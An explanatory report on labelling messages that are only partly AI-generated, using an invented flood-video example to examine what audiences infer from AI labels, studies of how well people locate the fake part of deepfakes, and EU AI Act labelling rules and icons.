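# Labelling messages that are only partly made by AI: what audiences understand, and what the labels do to trust

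## What a partly synthetic message is, and what a disclosure can do to belief

A partly synthetic message is one in which AI made or altered at least one part, but not every part. Examples include a filmed interview dubbed with a cloned voice and an accurate news report with a generated picture. A disclosure can cover the whole message or name the part that AI made or altered, and this choice affects what people believe about the rest of the message.

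In an invented case, a woman films her flooded street on her phone for 40 seconds and describes the scene in Portuguese. A regional news site keeps her footage uncut, translates her words into English, and replaces the original sound with an AI clone of her voice reading the translation. A language model writes a true caption: "The river rose two metres overnight and the town closed both bridges."

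The clip's three parts are its picture, voice and caption. A part is any piece of a message that someone could describe separately. Here each part is a modality, but parts can be smaller. If the site had used AI to erase a number plate from the lower left corner between the tenth and fifteenth seconds, the synthetic part would be that area of the image during those five seconds. In a long article, the synthetic part might be one passage.

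### Provenance, authenticity and veracity

Provenance is where content came from and what anyone has done to it since. Authenticity is whether a recording or image shows what happened in front of the camera or microphone. Veracity is whether a message's claim is true, however the message was made. In the flood clip, these properties differ from part to part.

| Part | Provenance | Authenticity | Veracity |
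|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | The woman's phone, uncut | Authentic: the water was in the street | No claim until someone attaches a place and a date |
| Voice | AI clone reading a translation | Not authentic: she never spoke these sentences | True, if she was right and the translation is faithful |
| Caption | Language model | Does not arise, since text records no scene | True |

If the same footage appears above a caption about a flood in another town, the message is false even though the footage is authentic. The original caption would still be true if a generated picture of a swollen river replaced the footage.

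The European Commission (2026) makes nearly the same distinction in its guidelines on the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act. It uses "authenticity" for whether content is what it purports to be in its source or creation process, and "truthfulness" for whether it is factually correct. The Commission's "authenticity" is the wider term because it includes the creation process, and so provenance. Under the Act, realistic AI content is a deepfake if it would falsely appear "authentic or truthful", so either false appearance is enough. The cloned voice in the flood clip can therefore still count as a deepfake even though the translation is faithful.

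An AI label is information about a message's provenance. It has some bearing on whether the message is authentic and very little on whether it is true, and much of the trouble with such labels comes from people using them as evidence of truth or falsehood. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that a label about the source gives the reader a category for the item but no evidence about the item itself.

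### Labels, marks and what they cover

A label is a notice that people can see or hear. A mark is a machine-readable signal in the content or attached to it, such as a watermark or signed metadata. Someone scrolling past the flood clip does not see or hear the mark, so the European Commission does not accept it as a substitute for a label.

A generic label on the flood clip would read "Made with AI", which discloses that AI was involved but not where or how much. A modality-specific disclosure names the synthetic part, as in "Voice generated by AI". The longer wording is meant to prevent over-extension, which is applying a label about one part to parts that are not synthetic. A viewer who reads "Made with AI" and concludes that the street was dry has over-extended the label, an understandable mistake because the label doesn't identify the synthetic part.

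There is some evidence that people assume AI made all of a labelled message. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026), in *Understanding AI transparency*, reviewed the research for an EU working group and concluded that generic labels don't distinguish light editing from full generation, and often lead people to make this assumption. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which labels lowered trust even in true headlines, because participants believed that AI had written the entire text.

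A label that names only some of the synthetic parts can mislead viewers about the others. "Voice generated by AI" doesn't mention the caption, which is also synthetic, so a viewer could reasonably assume that a journalist wrote the caption.

### Four effects, and which way each one points

People who discuss AI labels tend to run four effects together.

The simplest effect of a disclosure is to lower belief in the item that carries it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested for this on a probability sample of UK adults. Half saw a text labelled as AI-generated and half saw it unlabelled, and the label reduced the text's perceived accuracy. But the effect does not always appear. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read messages about four policy proposals. Of those who saw an authorship label,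 94.6% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how accurate people judged the message, how far it moved their attitudes, or whether they meant to share it. The effect can also depend on what people think the surrounding items are. In an experiment summarised in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Jakesch and colleagues presented identical human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of either a person or an AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants thought they were looking at a mixture of human-written and AI-written profiles.

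Unlabelled items, by contrast, become more believable when some false items carry a warning. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. Because it raises trust, it is not evidence that labels make audiences cynical. According to the same review, the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. The counterpart for AI labels is the implied authenticity effect, in which labelling some items makes unlabelled ones seem more authentic. If a platform labels the flood clip but misses a wholly generated clip just below it, the generated clip may look more like a real recording than it would if neither clip were labelled.

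The inference behind this is reasonable. Suppose a feed holds 100 clips, of which 20 are synthetic, and the platform correctly labels 10 of the synthetic ones. Its coverage, the share of synthetic items that carry a label, is 50%. With nothing else to go on, a viewer should put the chance that an unlabelled clip is synthetic at 10 in 90, or about 11%, down from 20% without labels. Trusting unlabelled clips a little more is therefore correct on average. The harm is that viewers also give this extra trust to the 10 synthetic clips the platform missed.

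General scepticism is a drop in belief in all content, including authentic content. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article about evidence before the International Criminal Court, cites the philosopher Don Fallis for the worry that deepfakes weaken ordinary trust in audiovisual evidence as well as adding falsehoods. Labels could conceivably add to this by reminding people many times a day that fakes exist. The woman's footage would then lose credibility even if the site had posted it with her own voice and no AI. On an unlabelled item, implied authenticity raises belief and general scepticism lowers it, so a before-and-after comparison captures only their combined effect. A result near zero may mean that neither effect occurred or that the two roughly cancelled out.

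The last of the four, the liar's dividend, is the benefit a particular person gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake. The phrase comes from the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. In an example from *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, a commander confronted with a video of an unlawful order can claim that somebody cloned the audio, and the claim can have procedural value in court even if the judges eventually reject it.

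*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) documents an attempt to dismiss a real recording as fake. In July 2023 a recording circulated of the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol and others expressing views about the country's 2018 revolution that were awkward for them. Ardol replied in a public statement that "it is now easy to imitate anyone's voice". Investigations showed that the recording was authentic. Members of the public questioned by the researchers trusted Ardol's statement less than they trusted a tweet containing an actual deepfake, so his lie seems to have fooled fewer people than the deepfake did. One case from one country does not settle how much people usually gain by dismissing real recordings as fake, but it suggests that the tactic does not always work.

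*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as an inference, in which a denial should be credible in proportion to how common people believe fabrication to be. If viewers think that one such recording in ten is fabricated, and know nothing else about the case, they should initially give a denial of a genuine recording a 10% chance of being true. If they think four in ten are fabricated, they should give it 40%. General scepticism therefore increases the liar's dividend, but the two are different, since an audience can lose faith in recordings without anybody lying to it.

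Partly synthetic messages give liars an extra way to dismiss real evidence. The mayor of the flooded town, for example, might have promised that the river defences would hold. If the clip is labelled "Made with AI", the mayor can claim that even the news site admits it is artificial. The label "Voice generated by AI; footage original" would help the mayor much less.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

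A fall in belief can mean that people have become better at spotting synthetic material, or that they have become more inclined to call anything fake. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate sensitivity, the ability to tell synthetic items from authentic ones, from response bias, a general tendency to give one answer (here, "fake").

If two viewers each watch 100 synthetic clips and 100 authentic ones, a relaxed viewer might flag 80 of the synthetic clips as fake and, wrongly, 20 of the authentic ones. A wary viewer might flag 90 of the synthetic clips and 34 of the authentic ones. A test made up only of synthetic clips would rank the wary viewer higher, but the two have the same sensitivity, which is the ability to tell synthetic clips from authentic ones.

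To see why, suppose that every clip leaves an impression of fakeness of some strength. Synthetic clips leave a stronger impression on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and each viewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. It follows from the two rates:

d′ = z(share of fakes flagged) − z(share of authentic items flagged)

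where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the relaxed viewer this gives 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. For the wary viewer it gives 1.28 − (−0.41) = 1.69, which is the same to within rounding of the percentages. All the wary viewer has done is lower the threshold. The usual measure of response bias, minus half the sum of the same two z-values, picks this up: it is 0 for the relaxed viewer and −0.43 for the wary one, and a negative value means a leaning towards "fake".

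How much harm that leaning does depends on how rare fakes are. In a feed of 1,000 clips with 50 synthetic ones, the relaxed viewer catches 40 fakes and wrongly rejects 190 authentic clips. The wary viewer catches 45 fakes and wrongly rejects 323 authentic clips, which is five more fakes caught and 133 more authentic clips rejected.

General scepticism, in these terms, is a lower threshold with no gain in sensitivity. A good disclosure should improve sensitivity, and for a partly synthetic message it should do so for each part, so that people doubt that the voice in the flood clip is a recording but still believe the picture. Researchers cannot tell whether this has happened from a single question about whether the clip is "believable", or from an experiment in which every item is authentic. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* points out that many labelling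 studies use only human-made items, which isolates the effect of the label but leaves no way to estimate the effect of the actual source. Such studies cannot measure sensitivity either, because computing it requires both authentic and synthetic items.

### What EU law requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act now makes some of these notices compulsory. Providers, the companies and other bodies that put an AI system on the EU market under their own name, must mark its output in machine-readable form. Deployers, who use such a system professionally, must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Content that mixes human and AI material counts as synthetic for the marking duty, according to the European Commission, so the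 company behind the voice clone must mark the audio of the flood clip, and the news site must label it. The guidelines exempt image captions from marking but give an AI-generated storm warning as an example of text that needs a label, so an unreviewed flood caption may well need a label but no mark. If the woman had cloned her own voice and posted the clip as a private person, she would not have had to label it, since the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* places personal use outside the rules. Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems already on the market before August. Deployers got no such delay, as the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026)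 confirmed on 2 December that the grace period was expiring as planned, and that large companies that fail to mark their output now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

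## Finding out what people can tell without a label

A label is worth adding only if people learn something from it that they would not have worked out for themselves, so its designer needs to know how much they work out unaided. For a partly synthetic message, this means measuring both whether people can tell that something in it is synthetic and whether they can tell which part. A viewer who senses something wrong with the flood clip but wrongly blames the footage has succeeded at the first task and failed at the second. That viewer is arguably worse off than one who noticed nothing, because they now distrust the evidence that the street flooded.

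Most experiments measure only whether viewers can spot a fake, not whether they can say which part of it is fake. The best figures on the latter suggest that viewers who correctly spot a fake do little better than chance.

### Naming the fake part of a video

In *Unmasking Illusions*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2024) showed 110 participants 20 real and 20 fake clips of people talking. The clips came from FakeAVCeleb, a research collection published in 2021. Eight of the fakes had fake video and fake audio, eight had fake video with real audio, and four had real video with fake audio. Participants knew that half the clips were fake. Anyone who answered "fake" then chose whether the audio, the video or both were fake. The study's website showed them whether the clip was real or fake, but never which part was fake. Everyone later judged the same 40 clips again in a new order.

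Over the two rounds, participants were right 65.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Their average confidence was 77.6%. Half had read a warning about deepfakes beforehand, but it made no significant difference.

The paper reports how the answers were split, but not how often people named the right part. Of all answers, 16% called both parts fake, 15% only the video and 10% only the audio, for a total of 41%. Hashmi and colleagues take this as a tendency to blame the picture because, they say, each type of fake made up about 17% of the clips. But their description of how they chose the clips puts the shares at 20%, 20% and 10%, and the answers closely follow those proportions. The match isn't evidence of skill either, since the totals could match even if every answer were wrong. The error rates that the team published later imply that about three in ten of the "fake"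 answers were about real clips, where any choice of part was a mistake.

The missing figure is available for a similar test. For *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro paid workers in the United States in October 2025 to judge 48 clips from another collection, AV-Deepfake1M. Twelve clips were authentic, and twelve were included for each type of fake. Each clip received ten judgments, so the published percentages can be converted into counts.

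| What was fake | Judged fake | Judged fake and named the right part | Right part, among those who judged it fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 66 of 120 | 33 of 120 | 50.0% |
| Picture only | 50 of 120 | 21 of 120 | 42.0% |
| Voice and picture | 47 of 120 | 9 of 120 | 19.1% |
| Nothing | 27 of 120 | No right answer | No right answer |

Workers who caught a fake correctly identified which part was fake 63 times out of 163, or 39%. Picking one of the three answers at random would have given 33%. Workers answered "audio only" for 50% of the voice-only fakes they caught, but also for 51.1% of the fakes in which the picture was fake too, so that answer did not show whether the picture was real.

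The same counts give a baseline for over-extension without a label. Workers caught a fake with only one synthetic part 116 times, and in 62 of those cases (53%) they blamed the authentic part, either alone or together with the synthetic one. If viewers doubt authentic footage under a "Made with AI" label, researchers cannot attribute all of that doubt to the label without checking how many viewers doubt the same footage when it has no label.

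The test used only twelve clips of each type, and the instructions didn't include a reminder to turn the sound on, so some workers may not have heard the fake voices. Soprano and colleagues also ran the test on a second collection, from a competition called the Trusted Media Challenge. Workers caught 63% of those fakes, compared with 45% in the first collection. But when they caught a voice-only fake, they blamed the voice alone 1.2% of the time and the picture alone 72.1% of the time. Such a complete reversal is hard to explain by what viewers saw or heard. The category labels may have been mixed up, and until someone rules that out, the first collection is the safer guide.

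Combining several people's judgments doesn't solve the problem. Taking the majority verdict of the ten workers on each AV-Deepfake1M clip caught only 28% of the fakes, fewer than the average worker did, because a majority vote misses any fake that most of the workers miss.

Viewers also cannot rely on a general-purpose AI model to tell them which part of a clip is fake. Raza, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *MOZAIC*, gave 12 such models clips in which the picture, the voice, both or neither was fake. The best model chose the right answer out of the four 35.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It identified 43.6% of the picture-only fakes and 7.5% of the voice-only fakes, so it would be least useful for something like the flood clip. Detectors that the researchers trained on the same collection reached 98.4%, but this fell to 78.3% on fakes from a face-swapping tool left out of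 the training.

### Practice with feedback

Labels would matter less if people could learn to spot fakes with a little practice. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) compared the first and second viewings in their experiment. The figures match those of the 2024 paper to the decimal place, so the 2026 paper appears to be a fuller analysis of the same judgments, with a second set of 40 clips added.

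On the original clips, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%, entirely because participants caught more of the fakes. They missed 49.0% of fakes the first time and 38.8% the second, while the share of real clips they wrongly called fake barely changed, from 24.5% to 25.2%. On the added clips, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 68.2%, again with no significant change in false alarms.

The researchers don't settle whether participants got better at telling fakes from real clips or just became more willing to say "fake". Applying the formula from the previous section to the participants' average error rates gives a rough estimate that sensitivity rose from 0.72 to 0.95 and the leaning towards "real" shrank from 0.33 to 0.19, so both probably happened.

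But these were the same clips, and participants had already seen the answers. Remembering those answers would not help them judge new clips. Even on the same clips, the answers helped surprisingly little. Of the judgments that participants got right the first time, and that the website confirmed, 18% were wrong the second time. A test of whether practice replaces a label would need new clips in the second round and feedback on which part was fake, which participants never received.

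### When viewers cannot hear the fake part

Hashmi and colleagues required participants to have normal hearing, but Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *What I See is What I Hear*, recruited people with a range of hearing. Their 80 participants were 31 hearing people, 15 hard-of-hearing people, 17 users of cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve directly, and 17 d/Deaf people without implants (the spelling covers both profound hearing loss and membership of Deaf culture). Each person watched 30 clips without captions and judged whether each was real or fake. Fifteen were real, two had only the voice faked, four had only the picture faked and nine had both faked.

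| Share of clips judged fake | Real clips | Voice only fake | Picture only fake | Both fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 11.2% | 90.3% | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| Hard of hearing | 28.9% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 85.9% |
| Cochlear implant | 26.7% | 79.4% | 85.3% | 84.3% |
| d/Deaf | 33.3% | 41.2% | 86.8% | 85.0% |

The d/Deaf participants flagged 41.2% of the voice-only fakes (bottom row), but they also called a third of the real clips fake, so the 41.2% doesn't mean they detected two fake voices in five. A voice-only fake has a real picture, so it looks like a real clip to someone who can't hear the voice. The 17 participants made 34 judgments of voice-only fakes in total and flagged 14. At the rate they flagged real clips, they would have flagged about 11, and the difference is well within chance (p = 0.35). The d/Deaf group's sensitivity to fake voices was about 0.2, compared with about 2.5 for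 the hearing group.

There were so few judgments that these viewers may have some slight ability, as the 95% confidence interval around the 41.2% runs from 26% to 58%. But they did not recognise their own limits. When they felt sure of their answer about a voice-only fake, they were wrong 68.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for hearing participants.

The figure for hard-of-hearing participants needs the same correction. They flagged 90.0% of the fake voices, about the same share as hearing participants did, and Pasternak and colleagues describe the two groups as matched. But they also flagged more than twice as many real clips as hearing participants did, which lowers their sensitivity to fake voices to about 1.8.

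d/Deaf viewers did as well as everyone else once the picture was fake too. They watched mouths and throats closely, and several described blur around the lips or an Adam's apple that moved wrongly. For the flood clip, with its authentic picture, no amount of close watching would help. "Voice generated by AI" gives a d/Deaf viewer information that the clip itself cannot. Captions wouldn't fill the gap, because they pass on the words and leave out the sound of the voice.

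### Finding the join in a mixed text

When a person starts a text and a machine finishes it, identifying the synthetic part means finding where the machine took over. In *RoFT*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2020) turned this task into an online game. Players see a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time, starting with a sentence written by a person, and stop when a sentence seems to come from a machine. Once the machine takes over, it writes the rest of the passage.

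Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Real or Fake Text?*, analysed more than 21,000 rounds played by students on an artificial intelligence course. Players identified the first machine-written sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% expected from guessing. In rounds that contained any machine-written text, they stopped on a machine-written sentence 72.3% of the time. The second figure is weak evidence of skill, because a player who always waited for the last sentence would score 100%. Some students noticed that waiting earned easy points, and the researchers had to filter out their rounds.

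Most of the machine-written sentences came from versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so these percentages are of little use for judging how readers would do against a current model. Even within the experiment, the larger version of GPT-2 was harder to catch than the smaller one. One result depends less on the model. As a check on the players, the researchers included rounds in which the text switched to a completely different human-written news article. A player earned five points for stopping at the switch and one point fewer for each sentence of delay. The researchers expected these rounds to be trivial, but the average score was 2.75. Readers evidently find it hard to locate a switch even when the subject changes abruptly.

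One group of players did improve with practice. They had received a detailed guide to the typical errors of language models and earned course credit in proportion to their score. A second group, with basic instructions and a fixed reward, did not improve. Ordinary readers of a news site have neither the guide nor the incentive. Because the first group had both, the experiment doesn't show which of them worked.

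More recent experiments have mostly tested whole texts, with widely varying results. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews such experiments. In one, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones, and in several others professionals could not tell the two apart. By contrast, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that regular users accurately detected AI-written articles. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), which covered nine languages, reports that some individual readers got between 97% and 100% right on some sets of texts.

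Recognising AI text may depend on knowing what to look for, and many readers look for the wrong thing. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts and usually found the AI's text easier to read, but they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Feedback made them less likely to assume this.

The clues that successful readers used may not work on mixed texts. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* lists concrete numbers, names and places as signs of a human writer, and leftover formatting symbols as a sign of a machine. But a person who gives a model their notes supplies the numbers and names, and can delete stray symbols in seconds. The flood clip's caption gives a concrete figure, two metres, and has no formatting, so a reader using these clues would probably think a journalist wrote it.

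In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people wrote opinion pieces with a chatbot's help, and about half were first warned that a detection tool would scan their work. Judges then saw pairs of pieces, one from each group, and chose the one "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's piece 54.1% of the time, a small but statistically reliable preference. The question had no right answer because both writers had used a chatbot, but the judges didn't know this. The result suggests that people who expect a check use AI in a way that reads as slightly more human. It doesn't show whether readers can tell which sentences came from the chatbot, because nobody asked the judges to identify them.

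### Pointing to an altered area of a picture

Most of the evidence on still pictures is about the first task. Hashmi and colleagues summarise a 2017 experiment by Schetinger and others, in which people were poor at identifying forged images and often doubted real ones. They also cite Nightingale and Farid's 2022 finding that people can barely distinguish AI-generated faces from photographs. A designer cannot tell from either result whether viewers would notice that someone had erased a number plate from an otherwise authentic photograph, or where they would point if asked to find the change. Both results also predate current image generators.

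Pasternak and colleagues come closer, because they asked participants to explain each answer. Some participants mentioned the edges where a face or body meets its surroundings, saying, for example, that a face looked pasted on. Those who mentioned edges were right 97.7% of the time on fake clips but only 36.1% of the time on real ones, where they had usually seen a seam that wasn't there. So when someone can point to a suspicious area, it doesn't necessarily mean they have found an alteration.

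People asked to find the altered part of a picture tend to click on cars, faces and signs, which are also the things that people tend to alter. If the missing number plate covers 2% of the picture, it may therefore get more than 2% of the clicks even when nobody notices the change. A fairer measure of chance is the share of a separate group who pick the same spot when shown the unaltered photograph and asked to guess where someone might have changed it. Only clicks above that share show that viewers noticed the alteration.

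### How old stimuli flatter viewers

A recently published deepfake experiment may use old fakes, because researchers often take clips from ready-made collections, some of which are several years old. The 2026 paper by Hashmi and colleagues, for example, relies on clips from 2020 and 2021.

The older collections have visible glitches, but the larger problem for studying partly synthetic messages is how they fake a voice. Raza and colleagues point out that FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M use text-to-speech, which generates new speech from a script and so changes the timing. The new voice can drift out of step with the lips in the original footage, and a viewer may catch the "voice-only" fake by watching the mouth. Newer voice conversion takes a real recording and changes only who seems to be speaking, so the words and timing stay the same and the lips still match.

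Pasternak and colleagues tested both methods on the same people, who flagged 87.8% of clips with text-to-speech and 81.5% of clips with voice conversion. Participants mentioned the match between voice and picture in 45.3% of text-to-speech trials but only 29.4% of voice-conversion trials. When they cited how natural the voice sounded, their answer was correct 88.6% of the time for text-to-speech and 62.8% for voice conversion.

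It is sensible to check whether a voice matches the speaker's lips, but a good fake can mislead viewers who rely on this. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), a study of young adults, found that combining visual clues, sounds and background knowledge helped people recognise real videos. With deepfakes the same strategies failed, and people's confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. The lip check doesn't work at all on dubbed video. Viewers of the flood clip see a woman's lips forming Portuguese words while they hear English, but they would see the same mismatch if a human interpreter had recorded the translation.

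The age of the fakes cannot explain every difference between experiments. Pasternak and colleagues used tools available in early 2025 and discarded clips with obvious faults, yet their hearing participants were right 88.0% of the time, far more often than Hashmi's. The setting probably accounts for much of this difference. Pasternak's participants sat with a researcher for about an hour, could replay each clip, and had to justify every answer. People scrolling through a feed do none of this and aren't looking for fakes. Both percentages are better measures of how well people can spot fakes when they try than of how well they do at home, and neither would be a fair baseline for a label tested under other conditions.

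### Measuring the baseline for each part

It is safest to measure what people can tell without a label in the same experiment that tests the label, with the same clips and the same kind of audience. *MOZAIC* offers a model for the clips, although its makers built it to test machines. Each source clip exists in all four combinations of real or fake picture and real or fake voice, so any difference in the answers comes from the part that changed. The researchers also put the real voices through the same final audio-processing step as the fake ones. Otherwise, listeners might pick out the fakes by traces of the processing rather than by the voice itself.

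Hashmi and colleagues and Soprano and colleagues both asked about the parts of a clip only after a viewer had answered "fake", so they didn't learn what viewers who answered "real" thought of the parts. Studies should also ask every viewer two questions about every clip: "Is this a recording of the speaker's own voice?" and "Did a camera record this picture?"

Suppose that 25% of viewers doubt the voice when the whole clip is authentic, and 70% doubt it when the voice is a clone. The formula gives a sensitivity of 1.20 for the voice. Now suppose that 45% doubt the voice when only the picture is fake. The extra 20 percentage points, compared with the authentic clip, are over-extension that occurs without any label. A label on the picture should bring that 45% down towards 25%, and a label on the cloned voice should push the 70% up.

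## Choosing what the label says: whether AI was used, how much, or in which part

People who spot a fake often can't tell which part of it is fake, and a label stating only that AI was used doesn't help them find that part. To write a more exact label, a publisher needs to know more about how the message was made. The table gives five levels of detail, each with an invented label for the flood clip.

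| What the label states | On the flood clip | What the publisher must know | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was involved | "AI" | That someone used AI for more than a routine edit | Which part, how much, what kind of change |
| Generated or modified | "AI modified" | Whether any human-made material remains | Which material that is |
| A grade | "AI involvement: medium" | How to weigh the parts against each other | Which parts earned the grade |
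| The synthetic parts | "Voice and caption generated by AI" | Where each part came from | Whether the woman ever said anything like this |
| The parts and what AI did | "Voice: AI clone of the speaker, reading a translation. Caption: written by AI. Footage: uncut." | Every step between her phone and the website | Whether the translation is right and the street is in the town named |

### Saying only that AI was involved

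Instagram's "AI info" label indicates only that AI was used, as does the basic EU icon, the letters "AI", when it appears alone. For labels like these, the publisher only has to decide whether the use of AI was large enough to mention.

That decision can't rest on the type of edit alone. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) summarises the European Commission's guidelines, under which cropping, colour adjustment and compression don't count, but removing objects or altering faces does. CCIA Europe (2025), a technology trade association, reported on the launch event for a study by Joan Barata, which also argues for exempting cropping, resizing and "common audio edits". Yet noise removal is one of the most common audio edits, and the EU's first draft rules listed it as a change to disclose if it makes an interviewee seem to be somewhere else. In the flood clip, filtering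 out the wind would be routine, but filtering out the roar of the river would change what the recording shows.

Meta's first AI label overstated AI's role in some posts. In spring 2024 Meta began putting "Made with AI" on Facebook and Instagram posts whose files carried industry-standard signals of AI use. Photographers soon complained that the label appeared on real photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on his picture of a basketball game and told TechCrunch he suspected that a change to Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it. On 1 July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info", explaining that minor edits with retouching tools had triggered the old label. In September it moved the label into the post's menu for content that AI had only edited.

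The signals may have been accurate. They recorded one step in the editing of a file, but Meta used them to label how the whole picture was made. "AI info" avoids that error but gives viewers less information, because it applies equally to a retouched photograph and a wholly generated one. When Rijsbosch and colleagues inspected the four platforms in their audit (Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube) in August 2026, Instagram was still showing some of its AI labels only in the post's description.

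### The EU's "generated" and "modified"

The EU began with two categories for labelling. Six independent experts led the drafting of a code of practice on how to meet Article 50 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the code is voluntary and adds no duties to those in the Act.

In December 2025, the experts Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues published the *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which sorts everything that needs a label into two classes. "Fully AI-generated" content contains no authentic human-made material. "AI-assisted" content mixes human and AI work, and the AI has affected its meaning, accuracy, emotional tone or something else that could mislead.

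The flood clip would have been labelled "AI-assisted". So would a presenter whose beauty filter makes her look ten years younger, a photograph with an object removed, and an AI summary of a journalist's article, since the draft's list of examples covers all of these. A viewer of the flood clip could not tell from the label which kind of assistance it meant. "Assisted" also understates AI's role when a voice is entirely synthetic.

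The drafters planned to fill this gap with an interactive EU icon. Tapping it would show "what exactly has been AI-generated or manipulated", using information from the machine-readable marks in the file. They hadn't worked out how to do this, and asked for technical suggestions.

Their draft also described the icon as a way to distinguish "different degrees of deceitful content", which treats how much AI a message contains and how misleading it is as the same thing. The flood clip's caption is wholly AI-written but true. The draft's examples also include "seemingly small" alterations that change the context of a recording, and these can mislead people badly with very little use of AI.

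The second draft, of 5 March 2026, dropped the two classes. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), described the taxonomy as "completely removed" and presented the new version as simpler and less burdensome. The draft left the interactive icon to a proposed task force, which signatories could choose whether to support.

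The final Code, published on 10 June 2026, has three icons. The basic one reads "AI", and the other two bring back the old distinction in a different form, as "AI generated" and "AI modified". Signatories must use the letters "AI", but they may put them in an equivalent design of their own. The Code only encourages them to add "generated" or "modified", or to say what AI changed, such as a face. The first draft had proposed naming the changed part in the icon itself.

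The law firm Bird & Bird gives one possible reason, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising. "Generated" suggests that a work has no human author, and copyright doesn't protect works without one, so some publishers might have lost their rights if they had been required to choose between the two words. If that is right, publishers also have a motive to choose "modified" in borderline cases, and audiences should not infer too much from the choice.

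"Modified" covers less than "assisted" did. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* defines the "modified" icon as being for existing human-made content that AI has partly changed, and the "generated" icon as being for content with no human-made elements apart from the prompt. If a publisher treats a journalist's article with a generated picture as one item, neither icon fits, because a person wrote the text and AI did not change it. If the publisher treats the picture as a separate item, the "generated" icon fits the picture.

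So the publisher has to decide what the icon applies to before choosing one. On the flood clip, "AI modified" suits the video, where a clone replaced the original sound, and "AI generated" suits the caption. A single icon for the whole post would be wrong for either the video or the caption.

Even where "modified" is accurate, it can leave out what the viewer most needs to know. One of the Commission's examples is an authentic photograph of an empty apartment that someone has furnished with AI. A buyer who sees "AI modified" on it can't tell whether the seller added furniture or removed a damp patch.

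### What the icon tests found

The Commission tested candidate designs on users in several member states. Its icons page reports that performance "improved across all measures" when a text label such as "modified" accompanied the basic icon. The tests covered perceived authenticity, noticeability and recognition, understandability, and trust, but the annex to the Code claims that adding words gave a significant advantage only in noticeability and clarity. Freshfields also highlights these two in its summary.

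The narrower claim is safer to rely on, partly because it is unclear what would count as an improvement in trust. Adding a word to a deepfake's icon might be a success if it made people trust the icon more, but hardly if it made them trust the deepfake more.

The annex gives no sample size, scores or test questions, though it says the findings and methodology will be made public. Without those figures, a designer can't tell whether the extra word helped a little or a lot. The annex also doesn't report whether people who read "modified" could say what AI had modified. The tests support adding a word to the letters "AI", but they don't show that "modified" is the best word or how it compares with a label that names the part where AI was used.

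### Grading the amount of AI

A scale can give more detail than two classes while staying short. The REAL rating, a proposal from October 2026, has six levels. Several European countries already use a scale on food labels, where Nutri-Score gives each product a letter from A to E.

Nutri-Score can do this because it has a published formula for combining sugar, salt, fibre and other contents into one number. There is no obvious formula for AI involvement. In the flood clip, two of the three parts are synthetic, so a count of parts gives 67%. None of the picture is synthetic, so a count of pixels gives 0%. Every word the viewer hears or reads came from an AI system, so a count of words gives 100%. A rating scheme could pick one of these methods and apply it consistently, but both the publisher and the viewer would need to know which one.

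The larger difficulty is that the same amount of AI can do more damage in one part of a message than in another. Suppose that another site generates footage of a flooded street, keeps the woman's real voice and has a journalist write the caption. By a count of parts, this second clip is only 33% synthetic, so it gets a better grade than the original, even though its flood footage is fake. Anyone using the grade to decide whether the street was under water would trust the wrong clip more.

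A grade may still be useful to someone who wants to read mostly human writing, or to pay human illustrators, because that person cares how much AI was used and may not mind where. Someone judging a partly synthetic message as evidence needs to know which parts AI made.

### Naming the synthetic part

YouTube has come close to naming the part of a video that was changed. The notice it introduced in 2024 for altered or synthetic videos reads "Sound or visuals were significantly edited or digitally generated." Because of the word "or", viewers can't tell whether the notice refers to the sound or the visuals, or whether they were edited or generated. The notice would be true of the flood clip, but it would also be true if the site had kept the woman's voice and generated the street.

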